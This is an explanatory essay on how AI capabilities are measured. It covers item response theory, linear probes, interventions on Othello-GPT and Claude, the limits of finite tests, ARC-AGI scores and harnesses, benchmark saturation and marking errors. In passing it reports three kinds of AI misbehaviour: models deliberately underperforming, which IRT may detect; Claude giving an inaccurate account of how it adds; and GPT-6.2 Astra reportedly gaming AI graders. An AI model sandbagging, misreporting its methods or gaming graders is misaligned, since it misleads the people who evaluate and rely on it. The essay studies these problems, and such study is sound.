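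Defenders have a good answer to the last point if the Rasch model fits. Suppose two AI models have abilities of 1 and 2. On a question of difficulty 0, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 88% (odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1). On a question of difficulty 2, their chances are 27% and 50% (odds of about 0.37 to 1 and 1 to 1). The stronger model's odds are about 2.7 times as high in both cases because the difficulty cancels out. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* lists this property, called specific objectivity, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. Adding a third AI model may move the zero point of the scale but should not change the true gap between the first two. Researchers can keep the zero point fixed by reusing questions whose difficulty they have already estimated.

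If certain questions are unusually hard for one family of models, the Rasch model does not fit, and the gap will depend on which questions the test includes. The cancelling also fails when questions differ in discrimination. The list of abilities also depends on which models are sampled. If they all spell equally well, no spelling factor will appear, even if spelling is a separate ability.

The objection also matters less for predicting performance or spotting unusual patterns of answers, since neither requires the estimated quantities to be real abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Voudouris co-wrote, fits IRT models to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks contain more than 5,000 questions, and according to the researchers' summary, 1–3% of them were enough to predict performance. The researchers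 also look for unusual patterns, such as a model failing easy questions while passing hard ones, which might mean that it is underperforming on purpose.

For claims about abilities, Voudouris and colleagues accept that IRT can work if a theory predicts the difficulties. An extension called the linear logistic test model does this by calculating each question's difficulty from its features. For addition, the formula might be

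*b* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> × (number of columns) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (number of carries).

Researchers would use one set of sums to estimate how much each extra column or carry adds to difficulty, predict the difficulty of new sums with more columns or carries, and see how often models get them right. If the predictions hold, the difficulty rating reflects more than how often models fail a question, and the tester can write a new question at any level of difficulty.

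## Evidence from the model's internal workings and from further training

A formula can predict which sums a model gets wrong without showing how the model adds. The lookup table and the column adder give the same answers to every two-digit sum, but anyone who read their code could easily tell them apart. Neural networks are much harder to read because they consist of millions or billions of learned numbers. Researchers can still examine what a network calculates on the way to an answer, change those calculations, or train the network a little further and see what it learns.

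Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about a model: how it behaves, what information it contains, and whether it uses that information. They consider the third kind the strongest and the scarcest.

### Reading information with a linear probe

As a network processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the word from these numbers, such as whether it is a noun. A capability probe, by contrast, is a test that the model takes. A researcher trains the linear probe on activations from words whose part of speech is known. For each possible label, the probe learns a weight for every number in the list. It then adds up the weighted numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

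High accuracy may mean that the activations encode parts of speech, or only that the classifier has learned the task itself. If the activations merely identify each word, the classifier can memorise that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. Knowledge of grammar can't help with random labels, so the classifier can succeed only by memorising. They then calculated

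selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results, in percentages, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Classifier | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The small neural network was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it learned the random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but they were more selective on the second (31.4). They may have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

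*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a classifier could have memorised the real task.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to detect a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. Activations from early in the chain led to the right answer more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control used labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and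 all 50 main probes scored higher than the control.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's internal representation of it and checking whether the answer changes as expected if the model has the claimed ability. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento. Claude was evidently using the state to find the capital, not just recalling a memorised answer to a question about Dallas.

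The best-known early case involves Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves. It learned from 20 million random games, written as lists of squares, and was given no board or rules. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games could not explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

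Li and colleagues then tried to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, but a small neural network probe got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello-GPT.

Next, the researchers adjusted the activations until the classifier's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They compared Othello-GPT's resulting predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Those boards could not have appeared in its training data, so this is strong evidence that Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

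The earlier linear probes of Othello-GPT had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

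Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its move predictions. Late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it may use simpler methods when few squares are empty.

### How networks add

The earlier example of clock-face addition comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 made 13 instead of 126. They trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and worked out how it calculated the answers.

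The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and looks for the answer that matches the total. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score made up mainly of the terms

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. One term alone could not reliably pick out the right answer. With *k* = 14, an answer that is too high by eight still gets 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so adding the terms separates it from the right one.

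Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the same kind of removal to follow the two methods during training:

- **Up to 1,400 passes through the data:** the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400 passes:** removing the frequencies did more and more harm even on the training sums, so the network was coming to rely on the general method. Its accuracy on new sums stayed low.
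- **From 9,400 to 14,000 passes:** the memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

Testing the model on new sums after 9,000 training passes would not have revealed its general method, because the memorised answers added what *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls "noise".

Large language models can also combine methods. On its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the total was near 92. Another used a memorised table of single-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

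When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced calculation was different. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Asking a model to explain its method may therefore show only that it knows the textbook one. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that even an accurate report is often not enough to establish self-knowledge, and looks for calculations that the model uses both to make a decision and to report on it.

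The part of the model that handled "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contained no written sums. In a list of academic citations, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the part for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This reuse is evidence that the skill is fairly general, and a test made up only of sums could not provide such evidence.

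### Whether an unfamiliar method counts

Claude adds numbers by a mixture of estimating and looking up digits, which some people would say isn't real addition. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method unlike the human one must lack generality.

They consider the objection that human methods may be the right standard, since human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. They reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but models should not have to match them. If the definition of an ability included its physical basis in people, a computer could never have the ability, and experiments would be pointless.

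The clock-face network supports their case, because it adds by rotating around circles, which few people would do, yet its method works for practically every possible sum. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That seems generous, since the network cannot take 113 as an input, but it did learn a general method for the numbers it can take.

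The method still affects where a model will fail. Suppose Claude estimated 36 + 59 as 89 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85, so the answer would be ten too low. A column adder that failed to carry would also answer 85, but it would make this mistake only on sums that require a carry, while Claude's method could produce it on other sums too.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing a model's method helps to predict its errors. In one of the five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. The researchers first identified the part of the model's internal state that carried the key intermediate result. For each new question, they copied that part into the model's processing of other questions and checked whether the model then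 gave the same answer it had given to the new question. If it did, they predicted that the answer was correct.

They also made the questions less familiar, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. On these altered questions, their best method separated right answers from wrong ones 13.84% better on average than earlier methods. On familiar questions, the model's own confidence was almost as good a guide, so examining the model's internal workings helped most on unfamiliar questions, where ordinary test results are least reliable.

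Millière and Rathkopf could accept all this, since Huang and colleagues never ask whether the method is humanlike. An unfamiliar or mixed method should count against competence only if there is reason to think it will fail on relevant cases.

### Testing what a model learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for underlying knowledge without examining activations. They fine-tune a model (train it a little more) on small new datasets and see how it generalises. They call this an inductive bias probe, because an inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. A physicist who has seen only a few examples of forces on planets would expect the rest to follow Newton's laws, and a model that had learned those laws should generalise in a similar way.

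Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then made 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned the network on each dataset and compared its predictions for other orbits. A network that relied on those physical properties should make similar predictions for similar orbits, but this one often made different predictions for them, and it often made similar predictions for very different orbits.

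Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law makes proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup> for two masses a distance *r* apart. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). A comparison system trained directly on the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules that worked for predicting orbits.

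The comparison may be somewhat unfair. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the coordinates may have contained little information about that mass, which the network needed to calculate the force. But three of the five formulas also left out the distance, which can be calculated from the coordinates, so missing information probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

The same method produced less favourable results for Othello networks than Li and colleagues' interventions did. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned networks on some of the labels, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same board got the same prediction. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.703, compared with 0.708 for an untrained network given the same fine-tuning.

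The two results are compatible, because a network can use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues found signs that their networks grouped together different boards with the same legal moves, and the original task did not require telling such boards apart. Random labels are also a demanding test, because a network that represented every square correctly might still treat two boards that differed by one disc as similar and confuse their labels.

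### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

A good result after fine-tuning is ambiguous, because the model may have had the ability already or learned it from the new examples. Giving an untrained network the same examples helps to tell these apart. If it does just as well, the examples were enough to teach the skill. In a simpler task from Vafa and colleagues, tracking a position on a short line, the previously trained network scored 0.483 for consistency and the untrained one 0.268, so earlier training had evidently contributed something.

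Earlier training can also help in ways unrelated to the ability being tested, for example by making a network better at processing the data's format. A stricter control would be a second network trained on similar data without the relevant structure, such as Othello moves in shuffled order. If the first network still learned faster from the new examples, its advantage would more likely come from what it had learned about the game.

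Another solution is to make a change to the model that is too small to teach it the skill. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half each contained one altered detail. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

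The model always favoured "yes" over "no", but the gap between its internal scores for the two answers was larger for a valid conclusion than for an altered one 89% of the time. Subtracting a fixed number from this gap raised accuracy to 81%. Villuri and colleagues chose the number using other patterns of argument, and the model could hardly have learned logic from a single number. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly by shifting the gap in the same way.

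A linear probe did better still, ranking valid conclusions above altered ones 96% of the time on patterns of argument that were not in its training data. But 527 of the 600 altered conclusions reversed the meaning of a claim. The probe scored only 76% to 81% when the alteration swapped one name for another, and a method that just compared words scored 76% overall. The results are good evidence that the model could detect many false conclusions, but weaker evidence that it could follow a whole argument.

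The method can also find that nothing is hidden. In another task, the model had to predict whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves. The wrong positions came from other paths, so the position alone did not indicate the answer. On long paths, the model's scores ranked right positions above wrong ones 54% of the time and the probe's scores did 58% of the time, both close to guessing. On short paths, the figures were 59% and 70%, which suggests that the model had partly computed the answer.

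Villuri and colleagues also warn that when models write free-form answers, ten simple features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe can. A researcher who doesn't compare the probe with those features could mistake clues in the answer for hidden knowledge.

### Beyond narrow skills

Most of this evidence concerns small networks or single skills. Van Duijn and colleagues find it strongest for limited domains such as game boards, and mostly absent for models that work as agents. In 2025, Anthropic reported that tracing a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the calculation. No comparable work has identified a mechanism for reasoning in general, so Freiesleben considers the causal account of validity too demanding for such abilities.

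Another limit is that outside testers usually cannot examine the internal workings of closed models, although the developers can. *Mechanist* (2026) combines tests of how models handle people's beliefs with experiments that disable parts of the network. In open models, reporting what someone believed depended on a few identifiable parts. Judging the facts correctly when someone in the text believed otherwise generally depended on more parts, which were increasingly spread out in larger models. For closed models, the researchers could compare only the answers.

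Some researchers are trying to cover broader abilities without identifying a complete mechanism. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses several patterns in a model's activations to estimate how much a task requires factual retrieval and how much it requires reasoning, then compares these estimates with performance across benchmarks. The estimates could be used to check scales like ADeLe's, which rate a question's demands from its text. If a question is rated high for reasoning but the model's activations look like simple retrieval, the model may be using a shortcut.

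## Weaknesses that probes share with benchmarks

Outside testers usually cannot look inside closed models, so they have to rely on questions and scores. A capability probe made of questions can fail in many of the same ways as a benchmark. Most obviously, it contains a limited number of cases, while a claim about an ability covers a whole family of problems.

### What a finite test can certify

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when a model's answers to some cases in a family can guarantee anything about the rest. They assume the tester can question the model but not look inside it. The result depends on whether the tester wants to know the model's average accuracy or its total number of mistakes across the family.

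A model's average failure rate is easier to estimate. If a tester draws sums at random from the whole family and the model gets 1,000 in a row right, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, regardless of how the model works.

One sample can also cover several settings if they overlap. Suppose a model gets 98% of short sums and 80% of long ones right. From the same answers, the tester can calculate that its accuracy is 89% in a setting where half the sums are short and 94.4% in one where four fifths are. When settings have no questions in common, the tester needs a separate sample for each.

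It is much harder to guarantee that a model makes few or no mistakes anywhere. Suppose each problem is a string of *n* binary digits, and the tester may ask *T* questions, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. The tester wants to estimate the total number of failures to within *M*. For large enough *n*, the theorem says that if

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2<sup>*n* − 2</sup>,

no testing method can succeed at least two thirds of the time for every program up to a given size. The size limit only has to be at least a fixed multiple of *n*, so the result covers quite simple programs.

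To prove this, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski suppose that a coin toss picks one of two programs. One never fails, and the other fails on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The condition ensures that the tester's questions miss the block at least three quarters of the time. When the questions miss it, both programs answer everything correctly, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The true numbers of failures are 0 and 2*M* + 1, and no estimate is within *M* of both. The tester is therefore wrong in at least half of these cases, or at least three eighths of the time overall, which is more than the one third allowed.

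For example, there are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> sums of two 32-digit binary numbers. By the same reasoning, a billion correct answers cannot exclude a block of 4.6 billion wrong ones. A program with this fault only has to check whether its input lies between two limits, so it can be almost as simple as a program for Kripke's "quus".

Those 4.6 billion failures are only about one in four billion of the possible sums. In general, the theorem concerns failures that affect no more than about one case in 4*T*, and most users would never encounter one. Such rare failures matter mainly when a single mistake would be disastrous or when an attacker is searching for one.

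A tester who knows what kinds of mistake are possible can do better. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give the example of parity functions, which determine whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random questions would expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Language models' mistakes are less regular, but a good idea of which mistakes are likely, such as forgetting to carry a digit, can still help more than thousands of extra questions.

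The theory also assumes that the tester knows the whole problem family. If a generator leaves out part of the family, more questions from the same generator won't cover that part. This is why longer lines did not remove the endpoint shortcut from Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems.

### Practice on the format

A model's training data may include a test's questions, a problem called contamination. New questions prevent the model from recalling the answers, but its training may still have included questions from the same generator or in the same format. For example, Jiang and Zhai trained a version of Qwen3.5-9B on ordering problems, and it came to rely on the order of the names.

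Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish practising the kind of task a test uses from cheating with leaked questions (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*). They consider such practice legitimate, but it makes comparisons misleading when some models have practised more than others. They propose giving every model the same practice before the test. The scores then reflect what each model can do after practice, which is a slightly different ability. Outside testers also often cannot train closed models in this way.

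### The ARC-AGI series

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to design a probe that systems cannot pass through practice alone. François Chollet explained the idea behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that skill at a particular task is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

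In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers report record scores only on hidden puzzles, to limit contamination and overfitting. Between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve every puzzle, but not that a typical person would solve them all.

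ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 people played the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it, and a model scores well if it takes few actions relative to that baseline.

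The table gives scores as percentages and shows how quickly they rose. The ARC-AGI-2 figures come from a 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from ARC Prize, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

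| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | under 1 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7.8 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Models may have become better at learning new skills, practised on similar puzzles and games, or benefited from a better set-up.

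#### Help from the set-up

The set-up is the software that passes information between the game and the model. In July, OpenAI found that the standard version discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but the set-up also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the set-up to keep the reasoning and summarise long histories, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later found a larger gap when it tested GPT-6 Astra with both set-ups. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with the adapted one.

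Better models must account for much of the increase in scores, although The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the set-up ("harness") alone. OpenAI's changes had brought the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted set-up at every level of effort. Scores on the standard set-up also rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 81.2%.

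The adapted set-up seems the fairer test of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so discarding a model's reasoning adds an auxiliary demand. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it gives every developer's model the same interface and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should cope with it. But a ranking on that set-up partly reflects how well models write notes to themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard set-up and 97.5% on an adapted one.

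#### Practice on similar games

Hidden games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer can study the 25 public games and build thousands more like them. Outsiders do not know how many such games, if any, GPT-6 Astra was trained on.

Results from ARC Prize's public competition suggest that specialised work can raise scores considerably. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, and few people would credit so small a model with broad reasoning ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much larger entry, built on an open model, that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The entry was not trained on the test games, but one chosen submission for each test used extra reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Frieder credits the results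 to a combination of many choices, so it is unclear from them how much the extra training contributed.

Earlier practice makes it hard to measure learning efficiency as Chollet intended. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, so by ARC Prize's measure it learned the games more efficiently than people. But the measure counts only actions within the game being tested, and Chollet also wanted to account for earlier experience. A model that had already played thousands of similar games would need less exploration in a new one. Many of the human players had probably played other video games too. Without an estimate of the model's and the players' earlier experience, the action counts show only that the model solved the games efficiently, not that it is a more efficient learner than people.

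#### A gain in ability

Results on other games make it less plausible that practice alone explains how models perform on ARC-style games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Practice on ARC-style games would hardly teach a model to play a card game. But people have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so it is not a clean test of learning something new.

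In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a prominent sceptic, took the ARC-AGI-3 result seriously and called the model impressive. But he said that nobody yet knew how robust its ability was, and he expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

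The most likely explanation is that models have become much better at working out the rules of small, closed games, though practice contributed an unknown amount. A tester could learn more by changing the format while keeping the demands similar, for instance by adding chance events or describing the games in words. If the model's advantage over people then disappeared, practice on the format would seem to explain more of the result.

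### Saturation and adjustable difficulty

Once several models score near 100%, a test can no longer show which is best. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, called saturation, in 60 language benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

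saturation index = e<sup>−*R*<sup>2</sup></sup>

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The exact share depends heavily on how the uncertainty is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the calculation uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model gets 96% of 400 questions right and the fifth gets 94%. The test is then treated as if it had 20 questions, and its index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation. With the full 400 questions, the index would be 0.19, which counts as low. Using the actual numbers of questions left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of five categories, although the order of the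 benchmarks changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate of how many benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Not all of these are close to being solved, because the index can also be high when the best models are stuck at a similar low score.

Some common safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but only four had private test sets. The 14 benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest (*p* = 0.10). Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula depends on uncertainty, which falls as the number of questions grows. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that had resisted saturation despite long exposure, but ARC-AGI-2 scores have since passed 95%.

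A generator removes the ceiling on difficulty, because a tester can always ask for a longer sum or a longer line of people. This helps only if the tester can keep raising a demand that belongs to the ability being tested, such as the number of facts a model has to combine. A longer line mostly adds text to search, and a model that can run code could solve ordering problems of almost any length with a short program.

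Saturation also matters less for a capability probe than for a benchmark. A model that can do column addition should get every sum right, so a perfect score doesn't mean the test has failed. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar point about valid benchmarks, where scores at the ceiling can mean that models have mastered the task. But a perfect score is misleading if the test covers only the easy part of the ability.

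### Mistakes in the marking

Correct answers can also get no credit. The program that extracts an answer from a model's reply may reject an unfamiliar format, as it did with the sums that used spaces to separate thousands. The answer key may be wrong, or a second model used to grade the reply may misjudge it.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, models repair real faults in published software, and automatic tests check each repair. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that, in many of the tasks models often failed, these tests rejected repairs that worked. Some tests were too narrow, which can happen when they require a detail the task never specified, such as a function's name. Others checked for things the task had not requested. Models' scores had levelled off partly because of this faulty marking, and a tester could have mistaken the plateau for a limit on their programming ability.

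Errors in the answer key account for a larger share of a model's lost marks as the model improves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong. A model that truly fails 20% of the questions will lose about 224 marks, 13% of them because of errors in the key. If the model truly fails only 2%, it will lose about 49 marks, and the key's errors will account for 61% of them. The problem is worse for probes that require consistency. If a model has to get all four questions in a family right and 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still fail about 11% of families.

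A model that grades answers can also give too much credit. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. If he is right, its scores on model-graded tests may overstate how useful its work is.

Generated problems allow exact answer keys, though Jiang and Zhai's faulty example shows that generators can contain errors too. For other tests, the most direct remedy is for people to read a sample of the answers, including those marked right. Outside audits can also help. In October 2026, Epoch AI published reviews of four benchmarks, judging one verified and three flawed. It is discouraging that four others, half of the total, did not provide enough information for a verdict, but eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are.

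### Test scores and real work

A test that is marked accurately may still predict little about how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests several reasons: benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, they often choose a difficulty that separates new models from old ones instead of one that compares models with people, and developers sometimes train for the tests.

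To get closer to real work, Epoch AI gave six models tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People marked the results by the standard expected of Epoch AI's employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65% on 11 tasks. Hong (2026) then tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, and no model fully met the standard on any task.

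The two newer models score about the same on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a different index, but the two models got the same average on Epoch's tasks.

The gap may be partly chance. If the second round also had 11 tasks, a 62-point lead for Fable 5.2 on just three of them would be enough to produce it. Another test of professional work points the other way. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, biology and law, but describes it as bad at software engineering. "Real work", like reasoning, involves more than one ability.

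#### Whether a probe would have predicted the gap

None of the existing probes clearly would have. TasteVal seems the closest to Epoch's research work, because it tests how well a model chooses experiments. But Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took the top score on TasteVal, though some of the material may have leaked. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the best consistency score on Humanity's First Exam. Fable 5.2 led on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, but nobody had reason beforehand to treat that result as the best guide to office work.

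Breaking an overall score into parts would have helped a little. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch's index but three points lower on software, so nearly equal totals can hide differences. The breakdown did not predict the later gap on Epoch's tasks, where those two models tied.

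Hong describes models reusing existing ideas, settling for their first attempt, struggling to pick out the most important findings, and preferring their own work to better work by people. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often fails to understand what the user wants. Researchers could build a separate probe for each of these weaknesses, for instance by asking a model to choose the main finding from a set of results or the better of two drafts. They would then have to show that the probes predict how new models will do on real tasks better than an overall index does, which would take far more than six models.

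### Are rankings enough?

Testers may not need to make claims about ability at all. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them broken but fixable, and has studied why they drive progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that researchers often only need to know which of two methods works better. Similarly, someone choosing a model to summarise legal documents can try several on a sample of those documents without deciding whether any of them understands the law.

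Faults that distort scores can also leave rankings mostly unchanged. If 3% of an answer key is wrong, every good model loses about three points and the order hardly changes. The models that did worse on the new version of ImageNet kept their order because the new pictures were harder for all of them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks, which suggests that unequal training for the benchmarks had caused much of the earlier disagreement.

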